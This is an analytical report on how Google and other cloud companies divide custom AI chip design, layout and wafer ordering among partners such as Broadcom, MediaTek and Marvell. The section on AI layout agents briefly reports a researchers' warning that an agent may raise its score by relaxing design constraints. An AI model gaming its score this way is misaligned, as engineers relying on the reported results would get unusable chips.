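This is one person's recollection, and the customer's description of the TPU as a low-volume product is out of date. Anthropic's commitment alone now covers up to a million TPUs. At that volume, saving $9 million on layout saves $9 per chip. If the silicon in each chip costs $500, an assumed figure, a layout that is 2% larger adds about $10 per chip, which is more than the saving. A buyer with a large order should therefore care much more about the quality of the layout, and whether it is finished on time, than about the fee.

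Quality also depends on how well the engineers know the manufacturing process. *Agentic AI for Physical Design R&D* (Ghose, Kahng and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than 25% of the reduction in chip area below 7 nanometers to adjusting the process and the design to each other, and cites projections of over 50% at 3 nanometers and below. Layouts are also hard to move between foundries. A company that switches has to start with a new cell library, and Wong and colleagues say this causes more rework than any other part of the move.

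Foundries can run short of engineers who know their process. The Korea Times (2026) carried a report in June that Samsung might make part of "Icefish", a future TPU that Google is developing with MediaTek. The chip could enter mass production as early as 2028. Samsung declined to comment, and Reuters could not verify the report. A month later, *Samsung weighs outsourcing Google TPU back-end design as 2nm demand grows* (Wang, 2026) reported that Samsung was considering hiring outside firms for some or all of the layout of the TPU's input/output die, the piece of silicon that moves data on and off the chip. Demand for Samsung's 2-nanometer process had reportedly stretched its own engineers. According to *Samsung Reportedly Outsources Google's TPU I/O Late-Stage Design, Says Report* (Zafar, 2026), the Korean press named ADTechnology, Gaonchips and Alphachips as candidates.

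JPMorgan's comment, which Zafar's article also presents as disputing the story, came weeks earlier and concerned a report about Intel. *Intel’s Rumored 3 Million TPU Win For Google Gets Cold Water*, an earlier article by Zafar, said JPMorgan believed TSMC was making both dies of that TPU, the compute die on a 2-nanometer process and the input/output die on a 3-nanometer one. The Korean report describes a TPU with a 1.4-nanometer compute die, so JPMorgan may have been discussing a different chip. Its comment is a reason to be wary of rumors that Google is moving work away from TSMC, but it does not directly contradict the Samsung report.

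If the report is right, it partly supports the commodity view and partly weakens it. At least three outside firms could apparently do layout for Samsung's process, so Samsung has no monopoly on the skill. But Samsung would be hiring them because it lacked engineers, which suggests that layout labor is not plentiful. Samsung used to have enough engineers to do such work for Google in-house. According to TechInsights' *Pixel 6 Packs Semicustom Processor*, it took the logic for the Pixel 6 phone's processor through layout and sign-off, which saved Google the time and expertise.

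Layout on an older process is probably close to a commodity when there is no rush, but for a large accelerator on a new node, the buyer needs engineers who have already closed timing on that process and are free when the RTL freezes.

### AlphaChip and later AI tools

AI first drew wide attention in layout through floorplanning. In 2021 Google researchers described a system in *Nature* that Google later named AlphaChip. It places macros, which are large blocks such as memories, one after another. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying many placements and receiving a score for each based on estimated wire length and crowding. The researchers reported floorplans as good as or better than human engineers' in under six hours, and said Google had used the method on a TPU.

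Other researchers could not reproduce the advantage. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised) compares Google's public code with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes, keeps the improvements, and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. On a test design with 532 macros, made for a 7-nanometer TSMC process, annealing produced shorter estimated wiring and a better score on the measure used to train AlphaChip. It also used a fraction of the time and computing power.

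Google's researchers had objected that earlier tests skipped pre-training, which means training the system on other chips first, and Google later released instructions and trained weights. The revised study also tried pre-training, but all five attempts on one design failed to converge, and the study's earlier conclusions did not change. The study is good evidence against a general advantage for AlphaChip over older methods, but it can't show how well AlphaChip worked on Google's own TPU layouts, which are confidential.

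AlphaChip handles one step. Newer systems use a language model as an agent that runs the layout tools, reads their reports, makes a change and runs them again. One of these systems places macros, as AlphaChip does, but follows written design principles instead of training on each chip. *Progress and Roadmap Toward an Automated EDA R&D Engineer* (Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik, 2026) compares its placements with those of a human and two commercial tools on two test designs, Ariane and BP. Slack closer to zero is better, as are lower wire length and power.

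| | Human | Commercial tool 1 | Commercial tool 2 | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane: worst slack (picoseconds) | −88 | −154 | −144 | **−81** |
| Ariane: wire length (mm) | 4,681 | 4,057 | **3,994** | 4,424 |
| Ariane: power (mW) | 832 | 852 | **830** | 832 |
| BP: worst slack (picoseconds) | −97 | −144 | −182 | **−88** |
| BP: wire length (mm) | 25,916 | **23,144** | 24,080 | 26,987 |
| BP: power (mW) | 4,470 | **4,429** | 4,447 | 4,479 |

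The agent had the best timing on both designs, well ahead of the commercial tools but only 7 to 9 picoseconds ahead of the human expert. The commercial tools used less wire. None of the layouts met its timing target, and both designs used a 45-nanometer research library, far from the processes accelerators use today. Still, a general-purpose model with no training on the designs matched an expert at a task that engineers routinely finish by hand.

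Other agents cover more of the process. Ghose and colleagues report that one agent, which tunes the settings of the free layout toolset OpenROAD, matches the quality of a standard statistical method in about 40% fewer trials. *OpenLayout* (2026), published in November, presents an agent platform that takes designs from initial setup through optimization after routing, including fixing rule violations and closing timing. The platform clearly outperforms language models working alone or with reference documents. The paper also introduces a set of tests for advanced process nodes. In June, *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) introduced 353 tasks for measuring such agents and still described the field as "underexplored". Commercial suppliers sell agents too. Siemens (2026) launched one in March to coordinate tools from RTL through layout and sign-off, though its announcement is marketing, not a measurement.

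These results show that agents can do real layout work, but none of them compares an agent with a design partner's team on a full accelerator. Outsiders would find that comparison hard to run because foundries share the rules and cell data for advanced processes only under confidentiality agreements. In NYU's *DAC 2025*, the engineering professor Siddharth Garg said hardware agents lagged behind software ones partly because public data is scarce. He added that power, area and crowded wiring are harder to measure than success in software. Ghose and colleagues warn that a layout run can finish normally and still produce an unusable chip, and that an agent may learn to improve its score by relaxing the constraints.

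Agents reduce the labor in layout, which should make it easier for Google or Amazon to do more of the work in-house. Design partners can use the same tools, though, and a partner short of engineers, as Samsung reportedly is, may gain the most. A speaker from a tool vendor argued in Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Growing Impact On Chip Design And EDA Tools* that customers' expertise in running the design process will still matter, because otherwise "all the products would be the same". The vendor has an interest in reassuring its customers, but the argument is reasonable.

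The agents tested so far arrange digital cells and blocks but do not supply proven SerDes, so a buyer that chose its partner for those circuits still needs that partner. Chips are also getting harder to design. Wong and colleagues estimate that complexity grows by roughly 50% a year and designers' productivity by about 20%, so the effort per chip rises by about 25% a year. At that rate, a tool that doubled productivity would offset about three years of that growth.

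## Foundry management: buying wafers and taking the risk

Getting a finished layout manufactured takes money and good relations with suppliers as well as engineering, so even a buyer that can design a whole chip may leave the ordering to a design partner.

### Jobs for engineers

Test engineers decide how to sort good chips from bad ones. Test machines first probe each die before it is cut from the wafer, because one bad die can ruin a whole package. If a package holds two logic dies and eight stacks of memory, each with a 99% chance of being good, all ten parts are good in only $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, of packages. In blueone's SemiWiki forum thread *I'm having trouble understanding Broadcom's claimed AI revenue results and projections*, a former employee of Agere/LSI Logic, now part of Broadcom, recalled that the firm took on multi-die packages "grudgingly" because of this risk.

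Other engineers work on raising the yield. Even in a very clean factory, specks of dust and other flaws land on the wafer at random. If there are $D$ flaws per square centimeter and a die covers $A$ square centimeters, a simple model puts the share of flawless dies at

$$y = e^{-AD}.$$

A die of 8 square centimeters is close to the largest that the printing machines can expose. At that size, reducing flaws from 0.1 to 0.05 per square centimeter raises the yield from 45% to 67%. Some flawed dies are still usable because they have spare rows or because their faulty cores can be switched off.

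Engineers map the failures across the wafer to find their cause. Randomly scattered failures suggest dirt. A ring of failures near the edge suggests that one manufacturing step is uneven, which the foundry has to correct. If every die fails in the same spot, the fault is probably in the layout or the mask, and the fix may require new masks.

Production planners forecast how many chips the customer will want and work backward from the delivery date, allowing for the months that wafers, packaging and testing take. The parts also have to arrive in matching numbers. If a planner has 100,000 compute dies but memory for only 80,000 chips, 20,000 dies must wait in storage. A shortage of substrates, the small circuit boards that packages are built on, also leaves dies waiting.

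### Jobs for a balance sheet

The forecast soon leads to purchase commitments, often before anyone knows whether the chip works. MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone chips, had to reserve packaging capacity for its Google projects well ahead of production. TrendForce (2025), citing the *Economic Daily News*, reported that MediaTek had initially secured about 10,000 CoWoS wafers a year and that TSMC planned to raise that allocation more than sevenfold by 2027.

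Nvidia's commitments are far larger, reaching $390 billion in November 2026, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That is about ten months of sales at the quarter's rate. Schilling, in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*, describes the whole sum as supply commitments. Nvidia's memory commitments alone had reached $160 billion by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*.

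Stock ties up money too. Epoch AI notes that finished AI chips usually sell weeks or months after factories make their main parts. Financing $1 billion of stock for three months costs $15 million at an assumed interest rate of 6% a year. The bigger danger is that demand disappears, as it did for Nvidia's H20. Writing off a tenth of that stock would cost $100 million.

MediaTek's inventory reached NT$153.5 billion (about $4.8 billion) at the end of September 2026, according to *Shipped Chips* (Sean, 2026), a newsletter article based on the company's results. That was 127 days' worth, up from 68 a year earlier. MediaTek's operations used NT$4.3 billion of cash during the quarter, after bringing in NT$24.3 billion in the previous one. Sean links this to the company's first AI accelerator, which was still mostly in stock.

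In July, the board of MediaTek, which manages foundry orders for Google, approved a $5 billion financing budget, partly to "secure supply chain capacity" (Lilly, 2026, *MediaTek Bets $5 Billion On AI Data Center Chips*). At the end of August, MediaTek announced a sale of $3.9 billion in convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Nvidia, Google's main rival in accelerators, bought $3.5 billion of them (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *Nvidia invests US$3.5B in MediaTek's record US$3.9B bond offering*). Google's parent company, Alphabet, has also invested in MediaTek's convertible bonds (Liu, 2026, *MediaTek targets global AI leadership as Nvidia invests US$3.5 billion*).

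### Turnkey, COT and semi-COT contracts

Under a turnkey contract, the buyer hands over its logic and receives finished, tested chips. The design partner does the layout, orders the wafers and packaging, and adds a margin to everything it buys. Under customer-owned tooling (COT), where "tooling" means the set of masks, the buyer completes the layout and orders directly from the foundry, as Nvidia does. Under a semi-COT contract, the buyer designs the main die and the partner designs the rest, but the partner may still place the orders for both.

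| | Turnkey | Semi-COT | COT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the layout | Design partner | Buyer for the main die, partner for its own dies | Buyer |
| Who orders the wafers | Design partner | Partner for its own dies, either firm for the main die | Buyer |
| Who earns a margin on the wafers, besides the foundry | Design partner | Partner, on the wafers it orders | Nobody |
| Who pays for poor yield | Partner, if the price is per working chip | Usually whoever ordered the part | Buyer |

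The last row shows who would normally bear the risk, but real contracts are confidential and can divide the losses differently. Dividing them is especially awkward under semi-COT, because a fault in the partner's die can also destroy the buyer's compute die and memory in the same package. The two firms have to agree in advance who pays for those losses.

A turnkey mark-up works partly as insurance against poor yield. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 and holds 60 dies. At a yield of 67% it gives 40 good dies at $500 each, and at 45% it gives 27 at about $741 each. A turnkey partner that has promised good dies at $600 gains $100 on each one in the first case and loses $141 in the second. A COT buyer takes that gain or loss itself. If these are the only two outcomes, COT is cheaper on average when the chance of the good yield is above 59%. A buyer can be fairly confident of that when making its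 tenth chip on a familiar process, but not when making its first on a new one.

The partner also marks up parts it buys for the customer. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) estimates that Broadcom adds 15–20% to the cost of the HBM it buys for turnkey customers. A turnkey price also covers layout and licensed circuits, so it is hard to tell how much a partner earns from foundry management alone. One contributor to blueone's thread, who had bought custom chips from Broadcom, said they cost a four-digit sum each, several times what the foundry charged for packaged, tested chips. Another, who had worked with the design house eSilicon, said it earned far less on packaging and testing than on design.

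Leaving a turnkey contract is also expensive. The buyer owns its logic but not the layout, so it has to pay for a new layout and new masks and find replacements for any circuits the partner supplied.

### Clues in the partners' accounts

Published revenue gives some idea of who places the orders. A firm that resells finished chips books the full price of each one, while a firm that only did layout would receive engineering fees, perhaps tens of millions of dollars per design.

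In early 2026, blueone applied this reasoning to Broadcom, having previously assumed that Google dealt with TSMC directly. blueone used a published chart to put Broadcom's 2025 revenue from custom accelerators at $11–12 billion, and estimated that Google received about 2.5 million TPUs that year. If all that revenue came from TPUs, Broadcom received $4,400 to $4,800 for each one. Broadcom has other customers, so the true figure is lower, but it is still far too high for layout fees, so Broadcom must have been selling Google finished chips.

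MediaTek's figures support a similar conclusion about TPU 8t, its first TPU. The company forecast about $2 billion of accelerator revenue for the last quarter of 2026, according to Futurum Group's *MediaTek Q1 FY 2026 Earnings Driven by AI ASIC Ramp Visibility*. At about the same time, Counterpoint Research forecast shipments of roughly 400,000 units in 2026. Dividing the revenue by the shipments gives about $5,000 per chip. MediaTek designs only the input/output die, which should cost a small fraction of that, so it is probably also billing Google for the compute dies, the packaging or both. The estimate is rough because shipments may exceed the forecast and the revenue may include design fees. MediaTek has since raised its revenue forecast to $2.5 billion.

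### Who orders the wafers for Humufish

Humufish, a later TPU, uses TSMC wafers and Intel's EMIB-T packaging. Ming-Chi Kuo expects Google to receive 4 to 5 million units over the chip's lifetime, according to The Tech Outlook. Google designs the main compute die, and MediaTek designs the input/output die.

In May 2026, Kuo reported that Google had recently asked TSMC how much it could save by ordering the compute-die wafers itself instead of going through MediaTek. Kuo saw this as a sign that Google, once an easygoing buyer, had become strict about costs to compete with Nvidia on price. The answer matters less to MediaTek because it earns most of its mark-up on the parts it designs.

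Kuo doesn't give a figure for MediaTek's mark-up on the wafers. If we assume that the compute silicon in each chip costs $700 and that MediaTek adds 10%, Google would save $70 per chip by ordering directly, or $315 million over 4.5 million chips.

Kuo says TSMC would rather have MediaTek place the order. The two companies work closely together, and in 2025 MediaTek was TSMC's third-largest customer for advanced processes. MediaTek's size also makes it easier for TSMC to adjust when orders change. Suppose TSMC sets aside 5,000 wafers a month for Humufish, but Intel can package chips from only 4,000. If Google is the customer, TSMC has to find another buyer for the other 1,000 at short notice, whereas MediaTek may be able to use them for phone chips. This works only for wafers that TSMC has not yet started, and only if MediaTek has a phone chip on the same process.

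The story about Google's question and TSMC's preference is based only on Kuo's own industry checks. Other reports support parts of the background. Four days before Kuo's post, Counterpoint Research also said that Google was designing the compute die and MediaTek was supplying the input/output die. It said Google's main motive was to avoid mark-ups, though it was discussing the mark-up on memory.

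Wccftech's *Google Taps MediaTek to Build TPUv9 “Triggerfish”* also says that Google is responsible for the compute die, but it assigns "back-end design" to MediaTek. If that work includes the compute die's layout, Google would need the rights to the finished layout before ordering the wafers.

It is still not public who will place the order, but Google has kept working with MediaTek. In June, Kuo reported that Google had chosen the company again for Triggerfish, an upgraded version of Humufish, according to TweakTown's *Google taps MediaTek to build its next Triggerfish TPU chip*.

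### Whether Google needs MediaTek's standing

If Kuo is right, Google can remove the mark-up on the wafers but may lose some of the flexibility that comes with MediaTek's other orders. If each extra Humufish were worth $7,000 more to Google than it cost, receiving 1% fewer chips would cancel a saving of $70 per chip. However, Kuo reports only that TSMC has a preference, and does not suggest that TSMC would give Google fewer wafers for ordering directly.

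This flexibility is most valuable when a chip's schedule is uncertain, as Humufish's is. In May, Kuo expected it in the second half of 2027. In October, EconoTimes' *MediaTek-Linked Google TPU v9 Project May Ship in First Quarter of 2028* (2026) cited a report in Taiwan's *Commercial Times* that design changes had delayed work on TPU v9, the generation that includes Humufish. The first tape-out was now due in January 2027 and shipments in early 2028. Liu's *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* (2026) reports that MediaTek disputed the delay and said its main customer's second project was still on track for mass production in the first quarter of 2028. If TSMC had set aside wafers for Humufish in late 2027, a delay would mean finding another use for them, and MediaTek has more other products it could make from them than Google does.

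However, MediaTek's phone business may not be able to absorb many spare wafers. Lilly describes smartphone sales as "hitting a wall". When phone demand is weak, MediaTek can easily give up phone wafers to make more TPUs, but it has little use for wafers left over from a delayed TPU. MediaTek would therefore help TSMC much less when TPU demand falls than when it rises.

The cushion also shrinks as TPU orders grow. MediaTek's 2025 ranking at TSMC owed little to TPUs, since its first one was not due to enter production until late 2026. Counterpoint Research expects shipments of MediaTek's TPUs to approach 5 million in 2028, more than ten times the 2026 figure. By then much of MediaTek's influence with TSMC would come from Google's own orders, and its phone chip orders would be small compared with any large change in Google's.

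Google already does some of its own purchasing. According to Counterpoint Research, it began buying its own HBM with TPU 8t. It has also reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028 (James, 2026, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*). Accounts differ on whose idea it was to use Intel. Counterpoint Research says MediaTek proposed Intel's packaging, while HotHardware's *Intel Foundry Challenges TSMC Dominance With Massive Google AI Chip Order* relays a report in *The Information* that Google chose Intel after an extensive evaluation. *Google's TPU diversification challenges MediaTek and other ASIC partners* (Liu, 2026) says the reported plan to have Samsung make some TPU wafers adds to the pressure on MediaTek. A second foundry gives Google more bargaining power with TSMC, but it could also make Google look like a less dependable customer.

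Google doesn't need MediaTek's money, since Google's parent company is one of MediaTek's lenders. Google could promise to pay for a fixed number of wafers, whether or not Intel can package them, in order to buy the flexibility it would otherwise lose. TSMC would then need much less of a cushion, because Google would carry the risk, as Nvidia does. The $70 saved on each chip would have to cover the cost of any wafers Google couldn't use.

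Direct ordering also requires engineers to run tests and raise yields. Blueone argues that a company needs enough chips in development to keep a permanent back-end team busy, and the same should be true of yield and test engineers. Google now has several TPUs in development, so this is less of an obstacle than it was. Bajarin (2026), in *Custom ASIC Is No Longer One Market*, expects large cloud companies to keep outsourcing work that is "scarce, risky, or time-sensitive" and to take back work they can do more cheaply themselves. Ordering the first Humufish wafers is risky because the packaging is new and the schedule is unsettled. Leaving those orders with MediaTek is therefore probably worth a modest mark-up. Google will have little reason to keep paying the mark-up once Intel's output is steady and Google can predict how many wafers it needs.

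## How Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI divide the work

Each of the five companies decides what its own chip should do and appears to pay other firms for part of the remaining work. None has published a full account of who does what. In the table, "disclosed" means that a company involved has said so, "reported" means that journalists, analysts or industry insiders have, and "inferred" means that it follows from other facts, such as who sells the finished chip.

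| Chip | Front-end design | Back-end design | Foundry management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8i | Google (disclosed) | Broadcom (inferred) | Broadcom (inferred) |
| Google TPU 8t | Google for the compute die, MediaTek for the input/output die (reported) | MediaTek for the input/output die (reported); unclear for the compute die | Google for HBM (reported), MediaTek for most of the rest (inferred) |
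| Amazon Trainium3 | Amazon's Annapurna Labs (disclosed) | Mostly Annapurna Labs, with some help from Marvell (reported) | Unclear |
| Meta MTIA 300 and later | Meta (disclosed) | Broadcom (inferred) | Broadcom (inferred) |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Microsoft (disclosed) | Unclear, though Marvell has a part (reported) | Unclear |
| OpenAI's first chip | OpenAI, with Broadcom (inferred) | Broadcom (inferred) | Broadcom (inferred) |
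| Nvidia's GPUs | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia |

### Google's long partnership with Broadcom

Google and Broadcom have worked together on TPUs since 2014, through seven generations by Tom's Hardware's count. One contributor to blueone's thread described the split as "Google does design, Broadcom does implementation". The former Agere employee in the same thread remembered a similar arrangement for storage chips, in which customers brought their own logic and Agere supplied the interface circuits, did the layout and testing, and dealt with the foundry.

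Google has kept control of the compute die's architecture, the network between chips and the compiler. In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) argue that designing all three together helps explain why Ironwood gives good performance for its price. The link between Ironwood's two compute dies is faster than the links to other chips, so Google's engineers wrote software that adds up partial results inside each chip before sending them out. They ran it on the SparseCores so that the matrix units could keep working. On one large language model, this raised throughput by 4% to 14%, depending on how many requests the chips were handling. A firm hired only to lay out the dies would have had little chance to plan for such software.

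In April 2026 Broadcom disclosed two new agreements with Google. Under one, it will "develop and supply" future generations of TPUs, which supports blueone's conclusion that Broadcom sells Google finished chips. Under the other, it will supply networking and other parts for Google's AI racks until as late as 2031. Futurum's *Marvell Attaches Across Google’s TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B* (2026) applies the 2031 date to the TPUs as well, but Broadcom gives that date only for the rack parts.

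Broadcom also sells TPUs directly to Anthropic. According to LongPort's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*, about 400,000 of the million TPUs that Anthropic committed to are Ironwood chips bought from Broadcom for about $10 billion. That is about $25,000 per chip, so the price probably includes racks and networking. In these sales, Broadcom acts much more like Nvidia than like a hired layout team, though Google owns the design.

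### When MediaTek joined

Sources disagree about when MediaTek joined Broadcom as Google's TPU partner. Tom's Hardware wrote in May 2026 that Google had developed Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, with both companies. TweakTown also credits MediaTek with input/output work on that generation. But another Tom's Hardware article, *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*, says MediaTek joined Broadcom for the eighth generation.

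MediaTek's own statements are consistent with its first AI accelerator being Google's eighth-generation TPU. In October 2025 its chief executive, Rick Tsai, said the company's first AI accelerator project was on track to bring in $1 billion in 2026, according to Reuters' *Taiwan's MediaTek targets billions in AI accelerator chip revenue by 2027* (2025). *Intel EMIB yields hit target, MediaTek eyes 2028 ASIC ramp* (Liu, 2026) reported that MediaTek said in summer 2026 that volume production would ramp up in the last quarter of that year. Google had announced Ironwood in April 2025 and made it available to some customers that November, so Ironwood can't be MediaTek's first accelerator. MediaTek may have supplied one or two circuits for Ironwood, but that would be a much smaller job than co-developing the chip.

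The confusion may come from an old name for MediaTek's first TPU. TrendForce, summarizing Taiwanese press reports, once called it the "v7e", which sounds like a version of the seventh generation, but Google later launched its next chips as the eighth. MediaTek's managers haven't clarified this. According to Futurum Group, they speak only of a hyperscale customer in the United States, and the link to Google comes from analysts and reporters.

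### Which eighth-generation chip is MediaTek's

Google sells two eighth-generation chips, the 8t for training and the 8i for running models, and sources disagree about which partner works on which. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026) reports that Broadcom has the 8t, code-named Sunfish, and MediaTek has the 8i, code-named Zebrafish. Wccftech reports the same split, and heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) names the same partners. Counterpoint Research reverses the two, identifying Zebrafish as the 8t. Taiwan's *Commercial Times* also reverses them, reporting that MediaTek is involved in the core design of the 8t, according to TrendForce's *MediaTek Reportedly Adopts Dual Packaging Strategy With Intel EMIB, TSMC CoWoS* (2026).

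The number of memory stacks in each chip helps settle this. BestHub's *Why Google’s Split 8th‑Gen TPU Could Out‑Earn General‑Purpose GPUs*, a weak source on its own, lists Sunfish with two compute dies and eight stacks of HBM, and Zebrafish with one compute die and six stacks. It also calls Zebrafish the 8i. But at the Hot Chips engineering conference in August 2026, Google showed the 8t as the smaller chip, with six stacks, and the 8i as the larger, with eight (ServeTheHome, *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026*).

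Google's figures for a full system also suggest six stacks of HBM per chip. Google connects 9,600 of the 8t chips into one "superpod" with about 2 petabytes of HBM, or roughly 208 GB per chip. A 12-layer stack of HBM3e, the type BestHub describes, holds 36 GB, so six stacks would hold 216 GB and eight would hold 288 GB.

If the leaked descriptions of the hardware are right, Zebrafish is the 8t. The mistake is understandable because people expect a chip that only runs models to be the smaller and cheaper one. When Google asked its Hot Chips audience to guess which chip was which, a few people got it wrong. Google uses the larger chip for inference because generating text needs more memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic. The Next Web also expected both chips in late 2027, about a year later than MediaTek's production schedule and heise online's date for the first systems. MediaTek's chip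 is therefore very probably the 8t and Broadcom's the 8i, though the partners' names still come from analysts and leaks.

Google handles the compute die and MediaTek the input/output die, which can also hold important logic. On the 8i, Google put the engine that combines results from many chips into the input/output die, next to the network connections, so the data doesn't have to travel to the compute die and back. A partner that lays out such a die has to work on one of the chip's main selling points.

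Google also does some detailed design work itself. ServeTheHome reports that Google's AI models reduced the 8t's power draw and saved area on parts of both chips, which made room for more computing cores. Google could have made those savings in the logic, the layout or both, so they don't show who finished the compute die's layout.

### Whether Humufish is eighth or ninth generation

Humufish is the MediaTek chip whose wafers Google has reportedly considered ordering itself. Counterpoint Research, TrendForce and Ming-Chi Kuo call it the v8e, but the *Commercial Times* report on its delay placed it in the ninth generation.

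Company statements identify the project but not the generation. In February 2026 MediaTek said it was committed to a follow-on data-center chip with revenue starting in 2028. MediaTek's later description of its second chip matches Humufish. According to Liu, the company said the chip uses Intel's packaging and is on schedule for mass production in 2028.

Google will probably sell Humufish as a ninth-generation chip. The chip once known as the v7e seems to have been released as the 8t, so the "v8e" could easily move up a number too. Google has also expanded the eighth generation without Humufish, announcing the 8tx and the 8i Max on November 9, 2026 (Dotson, 2026, *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*). The 8i Max puts two chips in one package, and the 8tx uses AMD host processors instead of Arm-based ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized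 chips for AI agents and security*. Google releases roughly one generation a year, so an eighth-generation name would look old by 2028. In any case, "v8e" and "v9" in reports about Humufish refer to the same chip, so counting them separately would overstate MediaTek's orders.

MediaTek reportedly has a third order, for Triggerfish. TweakTown describes Triggerfish as a chip with a small general-purpose processor in the same package and two to three times as much on-chip memory as Humufish.

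### Marvell and its warrant

On July 29, 2026, Google signed an agreement with Marvell, an American chip company that already worked with Amazon and Microsoft. According to Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with US securities regulators, the agreement covers five kinds of product: inference accelerators, which run AI models; controllers for storage, network connections and memory; and near-memory compute, which does some calculations beside the memory to avoid moving data. All except the accelerators are supporting parts that "attach to the TPU ecosystem". Only the accelerators might compete with work that Broadcom or MediaTek does now.

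Earlier reports had described similar work. Before the deal, The Next Web's *Google is building a four-partner chip supply chain to challenge Nvidia* reported that Marvell was in talks over a memory processor and an extra inference TPU. In June, Saleem's *Marvell Scores Another Win After NVIDIA CEO's Trillion-Dollar Praise* (2026) reported that Marvell would design a networking chip for Humufish, to be made on Intel's 18A process. Marvell's filing confirms the general kinds of work but doesn't mention Humufish or Intel.

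In August, Marvell also gave Google a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It covers up to 58,970,907 Marvell shares at $206.58 each. About 1.4 million of them become available during the first year, however many chips Google buys. The rest become available in 240 equal blocks, one for each $500 million in revenue that Marvell receives from Google's custom products between August 2026 and early 2033. Google would have to spend $120 billion to get all the blocks.

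The warrant works like a rebate that grows with Marvell's share price. Each block has about 240,000 shares. If the share price is $S$, the rebate on each $500 million of purchases is

$$\frac{240{,}000 \times (S - 206.58)}{500{,}000{,}000}.$$

Futurum calculates that the warrant amounted to a rebate of about 1.1% with Marvell's shares at $230, roughly their price after the announcement, and would amount to 5.9% at the June high of $329.88. Google would gain nothing by exercising it with the shares below $206.58. Even a 5.9% rebate is much smaller than the 15–20% that Counterpoint Research thinks Broadcom adds to the cost of memory, so the warrant alone is a weak reason for Google to move work to Marvell.

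The $120 billion is a limit on Google's purchases from Marvell, which Marvell calls "discretionary", and Futurum notes that the company disclosed no minimum. Google would have to spend about $18 billion a year to reach the limit, while Marvell's target for custom chip revenue from all its customers is just over $10 billion in its 2029 fiscal year. Futurum doesn't expect meaningful revenue from the deal before fiscal 2028, which starts in early 2027, because the chips still have to be designed. Google can also give any of this work to Broadcom, MediaTek or its own engineers for the next generation of chips.

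Morningstar analyst William Kerwin sees Google's deal with Marvell as a way to support Google's growth, not to replace Broadcom. The business journalist 郑 (2026) quotes him in *谷歌牵手Marvell扩军TPU，北美AI芯片股权网愈织愈密*, along with a TrendForce analyst who expects Google's custom-chip shipments to rise by 70–80% in 2026. At that rate, Google could give Marvell a lot of work without taking any from Broadcom. heise online points out that the extra partners also give Google more bargaining power.

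### AMD and Samsung

The evidence that Google is working with AMD is much weaker. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly taps AMD to design next-generation TPU*, SemiAnalysis told clients in August 2026 of "market chatter" that the two companies were working on a tenth-generation TPU. SemiAnalysis suggested that Google might want AMD's CPU cores inside the chip package for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. CPUs often run the code or simulations that produce those results.

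That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that Google needs AMD. If the reports are right, MediaTek's Triggerfish already has a processor in the package. Google does buy AMD processors for its TPU servers, as the 8tx shows, but those are standard products, and buying them requires no joint chip design.

Samsung would have a different role because it owns factories. If the unconfirmed reports about Icefish are right, Google would gain a second source of wafers as well as a new partner.

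Liu (2026), in *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role*, expects MediaTek to do more for Google even as Google adds partners. More partners mean more work for Google's engineers, who have to agree specifications with each firm, check that the dies work together and find out whose part is at fault when they don't. Each extra design also adds fixed costs, though Google can spread them over millions of chips.

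### Amazon

Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip design company, in 2015. Annapurna designs Trainium and Amazon's general-purpose Graviton processors, and it probably does more of its own layout than the design teams at the other four companies. The main evidence is one remark by blueone, who has worked in chip development management and says, without giving details, that Annapurna "does its own backend engineering".

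The claim is believable because Amazon has enough chip designs to keep a permanent layout team busy. In December 2025 it launched Trainium3 and announced Trainium4 and Graviton5. By then it had also deployed more than a million Trainium chips, according to Tom's Hardware, so savings on each chip would add up quickly.

Tom's Hardware also names Marvell as a partner on Trainium. This seems to contradict blueone, but both can be right because a "Trainium program" at Marvell could involve anything from a small controller to the layout of a whole chip. According to Futurum, Marvell's customers usually keep the architecture and buy circuits that take years to qualify, including SerDes, links between dies and custom HBM work. Of Marvell's 12 custom projects at the four largest US cloud companies, three are accelerators and nine are supporting parts. The division of work may also have changed from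 one Trainium generation to the next.

The industry often links Alchip, a Taiwanese design house, to Trainium's layout as well. Neither Alchip's nor Marvell's share of the work is public. If Annapurna finishes its own layouts, Amazon could order wafers directly from TSMC, but it may not do so.

Amazon plans for Trainium4 to support NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's system for connecting its chips with other companies' processors, so that Amazon can mix Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs in one cluster.

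### Meta

Meta has published a schedule for its MTIA chips but has said little about how the work on them is divided. In March 2026 it announced four new generations, numbered 300 to 500, for deployment through 2027. It had already installed hundreds of thousands of earlier MTIA chips to run models for Facebook and Instagram. The MTIA 500, due in volume in 2027, combines four smaller dies in a two-by-two arrangement.

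Broadcom has confirmed Meta as a customer for custom accelerators. Given how Broadcom works with Google, it probably does MTIA's layout and orders the wafers, but neither Broadcom nor Meta has described the split. Counterpoint Research mentions MTIA as a possible future win for MediaTek, so Meta may be looking for a second partner too.

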